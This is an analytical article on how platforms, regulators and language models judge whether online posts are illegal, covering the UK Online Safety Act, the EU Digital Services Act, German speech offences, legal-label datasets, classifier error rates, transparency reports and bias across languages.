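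Even courts find some of these judgments difficult. In January 2010 a man joked on Twitter about blowing up Robin Hood Airport in northern England. A court convicted him of a communications offence, and he got the conviction overturned only in 2012, after a series of appeals. *The Bypass Strategy* (2024), an article about the OSA, uses the case to ask how a platform could decide in seconds what took the justice system over two years.

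Much of the evidence about whether a post is illegal lies outside the post. In 2025 an Australian tribunal overturned a takedown notice from eSafety, the country's online safety regulator, against a post by the Canadian activist Chris Elston. The post misgendered an Australian man, Teddy Cook, and suggested that trans people belong in psychiatric wards, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025). The statute required that an ordinary reasonable person would think Elston probably intended to cause serious harm. eSafety wanted the tribunal to consider only what a casual reader would see, but the tribunal held that the reasonable person could consider everything the investigation had lawfully gathered, including sworn statements and Elston's earlier conduct. On that evidence, Elston had never heard of Cook before the newspaper story he linked to, and he routinely wrote about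 trans people in this way, so the intent requirement was not met.

Context can also make harmless words criminal. X's lawyer gave the tribunal the example "See you in Melbourne tonight, darling", sent by a known abuser to someone in hiding. In defamation cases, the missing evidence may concern the person accused rather than the speaker's state of mind. For example, analyzing a post that accuses a mayor of taking a bribe won't reveal whether he took one.

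### Section 192 of the Online Safety Act

Section 192 of the UK's Online Safety Act (*Providers' judgements about the status of content*) sets out how companies should judge posts without a trial. It covers both a provider's risk assessments and the systems it uses to comply with the Act, so it applies to software and human reviewers alike.

A provider must first consider all the relevant information that is reasonably available to it. What is reasonably available depends in particular on the provider's size and capacity, and on whether human moderators, automated systems or both make the judgment. The Act does not explain how automation affects what is reasonably available. On a lenient reading, a company is responsible only for the information its classifier receives, which may be the text of a single post. On a stricter reading, automation makes more information reasonably available, because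 a program can retrieve the whole thread and the account's last hundred posts faster than a reviewer can open them. The stricter reading seems better, because the lenient one would let a company reduce its duty by using a classifier that receives less information.

If the provider then finds "reasonable grounds to infer" that the content is illegal, it must treat the content as illegal. This test applies to illegal content and fraudulent advertisements. For other judgments, such as whether a post is harmful to children, section 192 imposes only the rule about information.

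Reasonable grounds exist only if the provider can infer every element of the offence, and the Act expressly includes the mental elements. If the offence requires an intention to frighten, a threatening sentence is therefore not enough by itself. Something in the post, the conversation or the account must support an inference that the writer had that intention.

The provider must also have no reasonable grounds to infer that the user could successfully rely on a defence. Unlike a defendant at a criminal trial, the user may have no chance to explain herself. For example, a historian might post a terrorist group's leaflet without comment, where the offence allows a defence for scholarship. If nothing in her profile reveals her profession, the provider has no grounds to infer that the defence applies, and section 192 does not require it to ask her.

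When a bot or other automated tool generates content, the provider applies the same tests to the person it may assume controls the tool or, depending on what it knows, to the person who actually does. If an account posts 300 threats overnight, its operator cannot avoid the rule by arguing that a program has no intentions. The rule works less well when the operator did not foresee what the tool would write, because the provider may then have no grounds to infer that anyone intended the threat.

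When Ofcom examines whether a company has complied with its duties, it may consider whether the company's judgments follow this approach, including judgments that software makes alone.

### Over-removal and Ofcom's reply

In July 2023, before Section 192 became law, peers from several parties worried that it would lead companies to take down too much, according to the OSA Network's *Illegal content judgements guidance*. The law firm Bristows notes that the section's threshold is lower than the criminal standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt and may bring a broader range of content under moderation.

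If "reasonable grounds" means roughly that guilt is more likely than not, a company can follow section 192 in every decision and still remove many lawful posts. For example, if it correctly estimates that posts of a certain kind are criminal 55% of the time and removes them all, 45 of every 100 removals will be lawful posts. The Act also requires companies to have particular regard to users' freedom of expression, but it does not specify how many lawful posts a company may remove.

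Ofcom answered in its draft guidance that the test "is not a criminal threshold" and has no criminal consequences for the user. Services use it to decide whether a post stays up. Ofcom added that some risk of error is inherent in the scheme Parliament chose. *The Bypass Strategy* accepts the first point and defends a lower standard of proof, since a company that waited for proof beyond reasonable doubt would leave up much harmful speech.

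Its own objection is to a different part of Ofcom's reply, which told companies that they need not make legal judgments at all. If a service's terms prohibit more than the criminal law does, and the service enforces them properly, it has met its takedown duty. Ofcom assumed most services would do this. A platform can then avoid questions of intent and defences by writing rules that leave them out. For example, it could delete every discussion of self-harm, whether the writer is encouraging it or describing his own recovery. It could also remove every post that mentions Channel crossings, because assisting illegal immigration is among the offences the Act covers.

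Ofcom replied that its proposal did not call for services to act against legal content, and that companies may set broader rules as a commercial decision. This is formally correct but unconvincing. If the narrow rule is hard to apply and exposes a company to fines, while the broad one is easy and safe, the state has influenced the company's choice without dictating it. However, most large platforms already had broad rules before the Act, so it would be difficult to show how much section 192 has influenced those rules. *The Bypass Strategy* says that the danger may never materialise. It recommends that Ofcom state how much illegal content it will tolerate and publish model terms that go no further than the law requires.

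Ofcom published the final guidance with *Protecting people from illegal harms online* (2024). It consulted on an update between 24 March and 24 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications closes consultation on Draft Updated Illegal Content Judgements Guidance* (2026).

### Illegality and knowledge under the Digital Services Act

The DSA has no equivalent of section 192. Its Article 3(h) defines illegal content as any information that, in itself or in relation to an activity, breaches EU law or the law of a member state that is compatible with EU law. This covers both illegal statements and lawful-looking advertisements for illegal products. The definition creates no offences, so a moderator must usually consult a national criminal code to judge whether a post is illegal.

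The DSA focuses instead on when a company knows that content is illegal, because the hosting exemption depends on that knowledge. Under Article 16, anyone may notify a host of content they consider illegal. The host's form must make it easy to include an explanation of why the content is illegal, its exact location, the sender's name and email address, and a statement of good faith. A notice gives the host knowledge only if a diligent provider could identify the illegality from it "without a detailed legal examination".

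The British and European rules therefore treat a doubtful post differently. A user might report a sarcastic threat that one lawyer would call criminal and another would not. In the EU, the notice probably does not give the host knowledge of illegal content, because deciding whether the threat is criminal would take a detailed examination. The host would then keep its exemption from liability if it left the post up. In the UK, the host must decide whether it has reasonable grounds to infer an offence and, if so, treat the post as illegal. At least on paper, the EU rules protect the speaker more in doubtful cases, though a cautious company may still remove the post in both places.

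### German offences, the Rabat Plan and Brandenburg

Offences also differ, above all in how much they require beyond the words themselves. Section 86a of the German Criminal Code forbids the public use of symbols of unconstitutional organisations, including their slogans and salutes. The prosecutor need not show that the symbol stirred anyone up. An exemption covers uses for purposes such as civic education, art, research, teaching, or reporting on current and historical events. In 2007 the Federal Court of Justice held that a crossed-out swastika falls outside the offence because it plainly expresses opposition. A person commits the offence only if they know what the symbol is. Björn Höcke, a far-right politician and former history teacher, told a court in Halle that he had not known that "Alles für Deutschland" ("Everything for Germany") was a slogan of the SA, the Nazi party's paramilitary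 wing. The court did not believe him and fined him in 2024.

The first variant of Section 130(1), on incitement to hatred, requires a person to incite hatred or call for violent or arbitrary measures against a national, racial, religious or ethnic group, a section of the population, or an individual because they belong to one of these. The act must also be suited to disturbing the public peace. The Federal Court of Justice has interpreted incitement to hatred as requiring more than rejection or contempt. *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping* (von Cossel, 2026) applies the section to a post that says the "subhuman race of German potatoes" deserves to be wiped out ("potato" is a derogatory term for ethnic Germans). The post calls for violence against a protected target, since Germans are a national group. Von Cossel concludes that it is still not an offence, because threats against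 the majority do not create the realistic fear of exclusion that would disturb the public peace.

The Rabat Plan of Action is a set of recommendations that experts adopted in 2012 in a process organised by the UN human rights office. It interprets the duty in international law to prohibit incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence, and it proposes six factors for deciding when speech is serious enough for criminal punishment:

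1. the social and political context;
2. the speaker's position or status;
3. the speaker's intent;
4. the content and form of the speech;
5. its extent, including how many people it reached;
6. the likelihood of harm, including how imminent it is.

Only the fourth factor can be judged from the post alone. A sentence about "cleaning out" a neighbourhood is more dangerous from a minister on national radio during a week of riots than from a man with 40 followers in a quiet month. Platforms have good data on some of the other factors, such as reach, but a classifier that receives only text cannot use that data.

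American law sets the highest bar for punishing speech. In Brandenburg v. Ohio (1969), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader who had spoken of revenge at a filmed rally. It held that the government may punish advocacy of lawbreaking only when it is directed to producing "imminent lawless action" and is likely to produce it. Other categories of speech, such as true threats, are also punishable, but there is no general offence of hate speech. Zufall, Hamacher and colleagues (2020), in *A Legal Approach to Hate Speech*, therefore concluded that US law could not be the basis for a detection system and turned to European law.

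### One slogan from four accounts

Suppose the German government has banned a neo-Nazi group whose slogan was "Burn their mosques", and four accounts post it. A supporter posts it above the group's emblem. A satirist puts it under a drawing of the group's leader failing to light a barbecue. A historian shares a leaflet bearing it in a thread about how the group recruited teenagers. A news outlet uses it in a headline about the trial of two members.

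| Account | Section 86a | Section 130(1) | Brandenburg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporter | Offence | Offence | Protected unless the post aims at imminent violence and is likely to cause it |
| Satirist | Exempt as art or evident opposition | No offence if the mockery is recognisable | Protected |
| Historian | Exempt as research or teaching | No offence | Protected |
| News outlet | Exempt as reporting | No offence | Protected |

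The satirist, the historian and the outlet break neither of the two German sections, but for different reasons. All four accounts have used a banned group's slogan, so under section 86a these three are exempt only because of the purpose of their posts. Under section 130(1), an element of the offence is missing, because somebody who quotes a call to violence to describe or ridicule it is not making the call.

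The supporter's post constitutes two crimes in Germany but is lawful in the United States. The same words would lose their American protection if he sent them to a chat group whose members were already standing outside a mosque with petrol.

A text classifier trained on the slogan would give all four posts much the same score. A system that also received the drawing, the rest of the thread and the outlet's profile could usually tell them apart, but some variants would be harder. The supporter may add "for educational purposes" to his post, in which case only the rest of his account can show that the claim is false. Another supporter may repost the satirist's drawing with obvious approval, which turns an exempt image into an endorsement without altering it. A hash list would match both posts of the drawing, which is a strong reason not to add such material to one.

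### Labels taken from statutes

Most training data for hate-speech detection records whether readers found a post hateful or offensive. A few research groups have instead asked whether a post breaks a specific law. Zufall and colleagues used a 2008 EU decision that requires member states to punish public incitement to violence or hatred against groups defined by race, colour, religion, descent or national or ethnic origin. They turned it into yes-or-no questions that ask whether the post addresses such a group or one of its members, and whether it incites hatred or violence against them. If both answers are yes, the post is punishable.

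Ludwig, Zesch and Zufall (2025), in *Conditioning Large Language Models on Legal Systems?*, tested whether lawyers agree with one another by giving German public prosecutors 156 posts. Volunteers had invented the posts, because prosecutors would have had to open an investigation into every real post they judged criminal. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. The prosecutors reached 0.79, laypeople who had only the text of the statute reached 0.31, and laypeople who followed a checklist of questions reached 0.48. Legal training evidently produces fairly consistent answers, and a good checklist gives laypeople some of that consistency.

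The full dataset of about 1,000 posts includes 425 tweets that an earlier project had labelled abusive or insulting. Fewer than 1% of these tweets were punishable, so a tool that removed all 425 as illegal hate speech would nearly always have been wrong, though many of the tweets may well have broken a platform's own rules.

Zufall and colleagues then trained a classifier on the legal labels. Its precision, the share of flagged posts that really are violations, was 69%, and its recall, the share of violations it flagged, was 28%. It found about 11 of the 40 punishable posts and wrongly flagged about five others. It missed an antisemitic chant about building a metro from Jerusalem to Auschwitz, which names no group. It wrongly flagged a call for gay men to be castrated, which is violent but falls outside the EU decision because the decision does not cover sexual orientation. These figures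 are rough because the classifier had so few punishable examples to learn from.

For *Legally Enforceable Hate Speech Detection for Public Forums* (Luo, Bhambhoria and colleagues, 2023), legal experts labelled posts against eleven legal definitions and wrote additional examples because clear violations are hard to find. The task counts a post as a violation if it breaches any definition. *Hate Speech According to the Law* (2024) instead collected separate expert labels for each national law, which is more useful to a platform deciding whether to block a post in one country.

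### Language models and the criminal code

Ludwig and colleagues tested how well four language models from 2024 apply section 130(1) to 150 posts. The instructions ranged from the section number alone to definitions and examples from case law. The highest agreement with the legal experts was a kappa of 0.41. The models were reasonably good at recognising calls for violence but had almost no agreement with the experts on incitement to hatred.

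In one test, the researchers asked models whether the posts broke section 324, which concerns water pollution, or section 1000, which does not exist. The correct answer was always no. Command R+'s answers matched the experts' labels for incitement to hatred more closely when it was asked about water pollution (0.48) than when it was asked about section 130 (0.32). The model's answers evidently depended mostly on how hateful the posts sounded and little on the section named. Supplying the text of a statute reduced this problem but did not remove it.

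These models are old, and newer ones are far more capable, but von Cossel found a similar tendency in models including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1. When he asked six models simply whether a post was punishable under section 130(1), they found 89% to 100% of the punishable posts, but only 28% to 37% of the posts they flagged were punishable. Many of the models flagged Holocaust denial, which is a crime under a different paragraph of section 130 that the question did not cover. Longer instructions with definitions and a description of the logic did not reliably help.

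His alternative, Rulemapping, gives the model one element of the offense at a time, such as whether the post calls for violent measures, along with short notes from commentaries and court decisions. The model answers yes or no, and an ordinary program combines the answers according to the statute's "and" and "or". With the three best models, precision rose to between 80% and 86% while recall stayed between 82% and 89%. A lawyer can also see which element decided the outcome. But because the logic is strict, one wrong "no" on a required element means the post is classified as not punishable, and GPT-5 mini found only 14% of the punishable posts under this method.

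The main comparison probably overstates how well the method works, because it left out 132 posts on which the two lay annotators disagreed, which are probably the hardest. Another reason for caution is that Von Cossel belongs to the Rulemapping Group as well as to a Max Planck institute. On 102 posts that a legal expert had labelled, GPT-4o with Rulemapping found eight of nine punishable posts and wrongly flagged five lawful ones, a precision of 62%. The same model with the long instructions wrongly flagged 22 lawful posts in that sample, and the difference is large enough to take seriously despite these caveats.

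GermEval, a German research competition, asked entrants in 2026 to find tweets that break the laws on insult and defamation, sections 185 to 187. Gnadt, Meidinger and Aßenmacher (2026), in *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026*, tested several open models with different prompts. Their best prompted model in the main experiments had a recall of 74% and a precision of 44.5%. For every 100 criminal tweets, it would catch 74 and also flag about 92 lawful ones. A smaller model that they trained further on labelled tweets had a recall of 43% and a precision of 70%. GPT-5.5 scored 0.440 on a combined measure of precision and recall when the prompt gave only the section numbers and titles, and 0.716 when they split the question into legal steps and supplied examples. They had switched off the models' reasoning modes, so these scores may understate what the models can do.

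Gnadt and colleagues recommend such models for sorting posts before human review, and their figures support this. But the task leaves out much of defamation law. Under the labelling scheme, the analysis stops at a disparaging statement of fact, because a court would have to take evidence on whether it is true. The competition allowed only yes or no, so Gnadt and colleagues counted undecided cases as not punishable when they labelled the individual steps. A false accusation of bribery would thus count as not punishable, and the models mostly learn to recognise insults. Even a perfect score would show only that a system can apply the part of the law that a reader can apply from the text alone.

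### Helping users report illegal posts

Users also have to make a legal judgment when they send a notice under Article 16 of the DSA. Most have no legal training, and a language model could help them choose the right category and explain it. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) tested this with 450 people in Germany, using a reporting form modelled on Facebook's. Each participant saw twelve posts, two of which were illegal under German law. The cases concerned banned symbols, incitement to crime, incitement to hatred and drug sales.

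One group of 150 worked without help. A second received a single recommended legal provision with a short justification, the usual form of explainable AI. A third saw arguments for and against several provisions and no preselected answer, a design known as evaluative AI. In both assisted groups, the advice was correct for one illegal post and deliberately wrong for the other. The errors were of three types:

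- a near miss, such as section 111 on public incitement to crime where section 130 was correct;
- an overly broad provision, such as section 166 on insulting religions in place of section 130;
- a provision with no relevance to the post.

When the advice was wrong, 74% of the people who saw arguments on both sides still chose the correct provision, against 46% of those who received one recommendation. Plausible but wrong provisions misled people most and irrelevant ones least, which is worrying for legal advice. When the advice was right, the single recommendation led to 87% correct answers and the arguments to 82%, a difference too small for the experiment to confirm. The median decision took 204 seconds with the recommendation and 236 with the arguments.

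Neither kind of help improved the users' explanations. Two trained raters scored each explanation on its coverage of the elements of the offence and its depth of reasoning, and found no reliable differences among the three groups. A notice gives a company knowledge only if it makes the illegality apparent, so the company may keep its exemption when a user picks the right section but explains it badly. Sekwenz and colleagues suggest that an assistant could point out missing elements without writing the argument for the user.

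Better classification did not make people more restrained. After overly broad advice, 92% of the group given arguments and 81% of the group given one recommendation chose a severe measure such as removal, a difference that was not statistically significant. The study cannot show whether such assistants would increase mistaken reports of lawful posts, because the researchers excluded participants who reported the harmless posts.

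## Error rates and legal standards of accuracy

Researchers have reported a recall of 28% and a precision of 44.5% for software that looks for speech offences. Such figures mean little to a court until somebody decides how many mistakes of each kind are acceptable. Overall accuracy is even less informative, because if 0.5% of posts are illegal, a program that never flags anything is 99.5% accurate.

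### Four outcomes

A system that checks a post can be right in two ways and wrong in two. A true positive is an illegal post that it flags, and a true negative is a lawful post that it leaves alone. A false positive is a lawful post that it flags, and a false negative is an illegal post that it misses. The usual measures are ratios of these counts:

- accuracy is the share of all posts, flagged or not, that the system judged correctly;
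- precision is true positives divided by all flagged posts;
- recall is true positives divided by all illegal posts;
- the false positive rate is false positives divided by all lawful posts.

Precision is the share of flagged posts that are illegal, while the false positive rate is the share of lawful posts that the system flags. Lawful posts vastly outnumber illegal ones on most services, so even a tiny false positive rate can produce more wrong flags than right ones.

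Suppose users publish 1,000,000 posts and 0.5% of them, or 5,000, are illegal. The same classifier can work at either of two thresholds.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 1% | 0.05% |
| Illegal posts caught | 4,500 | 3,000 |
| Illegal posts missed | 500 | 2,000 |
| Lawful posts flagged | 9,950 | about 500 |
| Precision | 31% | 86% |
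| Accuracy | 98.96% | 99.75% |

At the lower threshold, the system wrongly flags only one lawful post in a hundred, but more than two in three of its flags are wrong. It is also less accurate overall than the program that flags nothing.

The result depends heavily on prevalence, the share of all posts that are illegal. At the lower threshold, the classifier's precision rises to 83% on a forum where 5% of posts are illegal and falls to 4% on a service where 0.05% are. A vendor's precision figure is therefore incomplete without the prevalence at which it was measured.

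### Choosing a threshold

In the example, the lower threshold catches 1,500 more illegal posts than the higher one but also flags about 9,450 more lawful ones, or roughly six for each extra illegal post caught. An engineer can calculate this ratio, but statistics cannot show whether the trade-off is worthwhile. The lower threshold is better only if missing an illegal post is more than about six times as bad as flagging a lawful one.

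Criminal courts lean toward avoiding wrongful convictions, even if some guilty people go free. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. Deleting a post is much milder than a prison sentence, so a legislator may reasonably accept a different ratio, and may want different ratios for death threats and insults. It seems easy to defend accepting six wrong flags to stop one more death threat, but not to stop one more insult.

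The outcome also depends on what happens after a post is flagged. If reviewers spend 30 seconds on each of the 14,450 posts flagged at the lower threshold, they need about 120 hours, and they may restore or clear most of the lawful ones. If the software deletes everything it flags, it removes 9,950 lawful posts. A better model reduces both kinds of error and makes the choice of threshold easier, but someone still has to make that choice as long as the model makes any errors. Meta moved towards the right-hand column of the table in January 2025, when it announced that its filters would need much higher confidence.

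### What the Digital Services Act makes companies report

Article 15(1)(e) of the DSA requires providers, except micro and small enterprises, to report on their automated moderation, including "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". The article does not set a minimum level of accuracy, so a company whose software misses half of all violations can still comply with it by reporting the error rate.

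The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) sets the common template. Companies must enter accuracy, precision and recall as numbers between 0 and 1, with separate rows for each type of system. Very large platforms must also break the figures down by official EU language. In free-text fields, companies describe how they calculated the figures and, where possible, how errors vary between groups such as demographic categories. They must also report a measure of users' exposure to prohibited content, for example its share of all views.

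The template has no numerical field for the false positive rate or for prevalence, so a reader cannot work out from the spreadsheet how many lawful posts a system flags. The instructions also ask for all three measures "for automatically removed content", but nobody can calculate recall from removed content alone, because the posts that the software missed are still online. Each company must therefore decide for itself which posts to test.

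### The harmonised reports of 2026

The largest platforms published their first reports using the template by the end of February 2026. The European Commission promised clearer information and easier comparison between platforms in *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026). Trujillo and colleagues collected the accuracy figures for the eight social media platforms, and most of the figures look excellent.

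The three published numbers also make it possible to check what each company tested. Let A be accuracy, P precision, R recall and π the share of violating posts in the test. Missed violations make up π(1 − R) of the test and false positives make up πR(1 − P)/P. Together these are all the errors, 1 − A, so

π = (1 − A) / [(1 − R) + R(1 − P)/P].

The last column of the table gives π for each platform, on the assumption that its three figures describe the same set of posts.

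| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violating posts in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 1% or less |
| Instagram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 | under 2% |
| YouTube (user content) | 0.989 | 0.864 | 0.0015 | about 1% |
| LinkedIn | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 | about 7% |
| Pinterest | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | about 74% |
| X | 0.988 | 0.998 | 0.987 | about 75% |
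| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 | about 96% |
| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 | impossible |

Facebook's figures fit a test on something like the ordinary flow of posts, in which violations are rare. TikTok's fit a test on posts already picked out as suspicious. Precision rises with the share of violations in the test, so TikTok's 97.6% precision, compared with Facebook's 96%, does not show that its software is better. TikTok's software might flag many more lawful posts if it ran on Facebook's mix. Recall is also easier to achieve on obvious cases, so TikTok's 93.8% recall may overstate how well its software would do on ordinary posts.

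Snapchat's precision, recall and accuracy figures cannot all describe the same set of posts. A system with 94% precision and 95% recall is at least 89% accurate however common violations are, so the company must have used different samples or averaged several tools. Snap's *European Union DSA Transparency Report (Version 2.0)* (2026) replaced the original on 1 April.

YouTube's recall of 0.0015 would mean that its software found 15 of every 10,000 violations. YouTube reported a recall of 0.9996 for advertisements. Trujillo and colleagues say the gap raises questions about how to interpret the metrics, but they do not identify a cause. One possible explanation is that YouTube counted only posts that software removed with no human involvement. Its automated systems flag nearly all the videos it removes, but YouTube says these systems usually send the videos to a reviewer. If so, the figure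 describes how YouTube divides the work between people and software, and it does not measure how many violations the software detects.

The second round was due by the end of August 2026. According to Hutchinson's *TikTok continues to add users in EU* (2026), TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the first half of the year, 94.1% of them by automated means without human review, up from 93.8% in the previous half-year. Hutchinson adds that TikTok's moderation staff has shrunk significantly since 2024. The software's error rate matters more as its role grows, but removal counts don't show how often it makes mistakes. On 2 December, the European Commission discussed the reports and the database of statements of reasons with the largest platforms and national regulators, according to its *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act*.

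### Accuracy standards for British technology notices

The UK's Online Safety Act provides for minimum standards of accuracy, but only for technology notices, which are Ofcom's orders to use accredited technology against terrorism and child abuse content. Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026), published on 8 May, sets out the process. Ofcom advises the Secretary of State on the standards, and the Secretary of State approves and publishes them. Ofcom, or a body it appoints, then accredits the tools that meet them. Ofcom may order a particular service to use a tool only after these steps, and only if it considers the order necessary and proportionate.

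Ofcom gave its advice on the same day. It supported accreditation by audit and rejected mandatory independent testing for now, citing legal, technical and cost concerns, according to MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026). An audit examines evidence about a tool, much of which its developer is likely to hold. In an independent test, an outsider runs the tool on material the developer has not seen. Digital Policy Alert (2026) lists the standards as under deliberation since the advice.

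The concerns about testing are understandable, since a realistic test of a child-abuse image detector requires images that almost nobody may lawfully hold. But an audit is a weak safeguard against a tool that performs well only on the developer's own examples. If Ofcom relies on audits, it should at least require developers to disclose how they chose their test data and what share of it was illegal.

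A detector's precision, the share of flagged images that show abuse, depends on how common abuse images are. Suppose a detector has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. On a test set of 5,000 abuse images and 5,000 innocent ones, it flags 4,500 abuse images and five innocent ones, a precision of 99.9%. On a service carrying 10 million images, of which 100 show abuse, the same detector flags 90 abuse images and about 10,000 innocent ones, a precision of under 1%. Both figures are correct, but only the second describes what the service's users would experience.

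Accreditation concerns the tool and cannot account for how common the targeted content is on each service. Ofcom can consider this later, when it decides whether a notice is proportionate for a particular service. The Act also lets a service comply by using the technology together with human moderators. The moderators could clear most of the 10,000 innocent pictures, though strangers would then have looked at them.

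Ofcom has also considered a looser standard for its codes of practice. In June 2025 it proposed that certain services assess whether detection technology exists that is sufficiently accurate, effective and free from bias, and use it if so. Each company would decide, at least initially, what "sufficiently" means. Ofcom is now due to consult on the broader range of harms in 2027.

### Errors against whose judgement

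All these figures compare the software's decisions with a set of answers assumed to be correct. In its first harmonised report, TikTok wrote that 97.6% of automated enforcement decisions were "confirmed as correct", as quoted by Social Media Today. TikTok reported the same number for precision. The quoted sentence doesn't identify who confirmed the decisions. If TikTok's own reviewers did, the figure measures how often they agreed with its software.

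Platforms make nearly all their moderation decisions under their own terms, so a reported error is normally a departure from those terms. Removing a lawful post that the terms prohibit, such as *The Terror of War*, therefore counts as correct.

A company that measures errors against its own rules can lower its error rate by broadening those rules, without improving its software. If it replaces a ban on praising terrorism with a ban on every image of a terrorist emblem, it will record fewer errors while removing more news reports and satire. A regulator who wants to measure over-removal needs a second set of labels, in which lawyers or an independent panel judge the same posts by the law.

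Even with an agreed rule, human reviewers mislabel some posts, and these errors distort measured accuracy more when violations are rare. In the earlier example of a million posts with 5,000 violations, a perfect tool would flag exactly those 5,000. A reviewer who labels all the posts and gets 1% wrong in each direction would mark 4,950 real violations and 9,950 lawful posts as violations. Measured against her 14,900 labeled violations, the perfect tool has a recall of only 33%. Facebook's reported 52% may mean that its software misses about half of all violations, or it may partly reflect errors in the labels.

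Measuring recall also takes a lot of work, because reviewers have to search through posts that the software left alone. At a prevalence of 0.5%, a random sample of 10,000 posts contains only about 50 violations. If the tool caught 45 of them, its true recall could plausibly be between about 80% and 96%. A company would have to repeat this work for each language and type of violation. Measuring precision takes much less work, because reviewers look only at posts the software flagged, and companies have a strong incentive to publicise that figure.

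### What successful appeals count

According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users appealed 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' internal systems in the DSA's first two years, and platforms reversed 30% of them, almost 50 million. This is strong evidence that platforms make many mistakes. But the 30% covers only appealed decisions, so the true error rate of moderation could be much lower or, for some kinds of decision, higher.

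Appeals data cover only the removals that users choose to contest. Appealed removals probably include a higher share of errors than removals as a whole, because people whose posts were rightly removed have less reason to complain. But many people with good cases never appeal, because they have lost interest, do not expect to win or do not want to draw attention to themselves. Suppose a company removes 100 million posts, users appeal five million of the removals and the company reverses 1.5 million. These figures are consistent with an error rate of 1.5%, if all the unappealed removals were right, and with one of 30%, if they were wrong as often as the appealed ones.

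Reviewers may reverse a removal to correct a plain mistake, because the user gave them information that the software could not have had, or because the company has since relaxed the rule. One faulty update that deletes a million harmless posts can produce a million reversals in a week. A reviewer who correctly applies a bad rule will uphold the decision, and the case will count as a success. Reversed removals also provide no information about illegal posts that remained online, which is the error that matters most to the victims of threats.

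Outside bodies provide a more impartial check because someone other than the company decides what the right answer was. The Commission says that out-of-court dispute bodies reviewed over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platforms' decisions in 52% of closed cases. *Plattformen schludern bei Hassrede und Accountsperren* (Glismann, 2026) reports that the Appeals Centre Europe has disagreed with platforms in more than 1,700 cases, some about excessive deletion and others about posts that should have come down. These cases are an even smaller and more select group than internal appeals, so their overturn rate is no better as an estimate of total error. The centre's decisions are not binding, and it says it is still pressing platforms to report consistently whether they have carried them out.

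Calculating an error rate also requires a reliable count of all the actions taken. Trujillo and colleagues compared platforms' own reports with the Commission's database, counting the actions that platforms took on their own initiative under their terms in the second half of 2025. For user content, YouTube's report contained 29.95 million such actions and the database 0.17 million. If YouTube had taken 100,000 of these actions wrongly, its error rate would be 0.3% based on its own report and 59% based on the database.

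### Unequal errors by language and dialect

Publishing an error rate for each group does not settle whether a classifier treats them equally. Suppose a classifier has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate in two languages, but 1% of posts in the first language are violations and only 0.1% in the second. Its precision is 48% in the first and 8% in the second. Recall and false positive rates are equal, but more than nine in ten of the posts it flags in the second language are flagged wrongly. A company can raise the threshold for the second language to improve precision, but the system will then miss more violations, including threats against people who speak that language. Adjusting thresholds cannot equalise every measure at once, so a legal duty not to discriminate has to specify which one counts.

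Real classifiers have been much further from equality. York and McSherry begin their 2026 article with documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen leaked from Meta. According to Politico's 2021 report on these documents, Meta's software for detecting terrorist content had wrongly deleted non-violent Arabic posts 77% of the time. The wording is ambiguous, but it almost certainly means that 77% of the deletions were wrong, a precision of 23%, because deleting 77% of all harmless Arabic posts would have removed most Arabic content from the service.

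In 2022 Business for Social Responsibility, a consultancy that Meta had commissioned, reported that the company had removed too many Arabic posts and too few Hebrew ones during the May 2021 fighting in Israel and Gaza. The consultancy attributed this partly to Meta having a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew.

Dialects cause a similar problem within one language. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) found that annotators of widely used tweet collections tended to rate African American English as more toxic. Models trained on their labels reproduced this bias and were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in that dialect. Annotators who were made aware of a tweet's dialect were significantly less likely to call it offensive, so the bias came largely from not recognising how the author ordinarily spoke.

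These findings are outdated as measurements because they concern older classifiers, and current language models handle far more languages and usages. The DSA's language figures should show whether the inequality persists, but at present they do not. According to Trujillo and colleagues, only Facebook and Instagram gave metrics for all 24 official languages in the first harmonised reports, while X covered seven. TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat reported by country, and Snapchat explained that it does not generally track the language of posts. Country figures are a poor substitute, since a Belgian average mixes Dutch, French, German and every other language that people in Belgium write in.

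Full compliance would still leave large gaps. The duty covers only official languages, so it omits Arabic, Turkish and Russian, which millions of people in the EU speak. A single figure for German combines every dialect and every immigrant community's slang. Under the template, services report differences between demographic groups only where possible, and in a text box. A better rule would require separate figures for any language with a substantial number of users on the service, and tests on samples labelled by speakers of minority dialects.

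### Equally accurate models that disagree

Two models can have identical error rates, both overall and for every group, and still treat individual users differently. Suppose a company tests two classifiers on the same 10,000 posts and each misjudges 500, so that both are 95% accurate. If 200 of those errors are shared, each classifier also misjudges 300 posts that the other gets right, and they disagree about 600 posts in total. The outcome for those 600 posts depends on which classifier the company happens to install.

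Models that perform equally well on average can give conflicting answers about the same posts, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (Gomez, Machado et al., 2024) found this in language models that detect toxic text. Changing the random seed, the arbitrary number that sets a model's starting values before training, could be enough to change the answers. The arbitrariness also affected some social groups more than others. The study used models from 2024, and more accurate models can disagree on fewer posts, because two models that are each wrong on 1% of posts can differ on at most 2%. On a platform with a billion posts a day, that is still up to 20 million posts.

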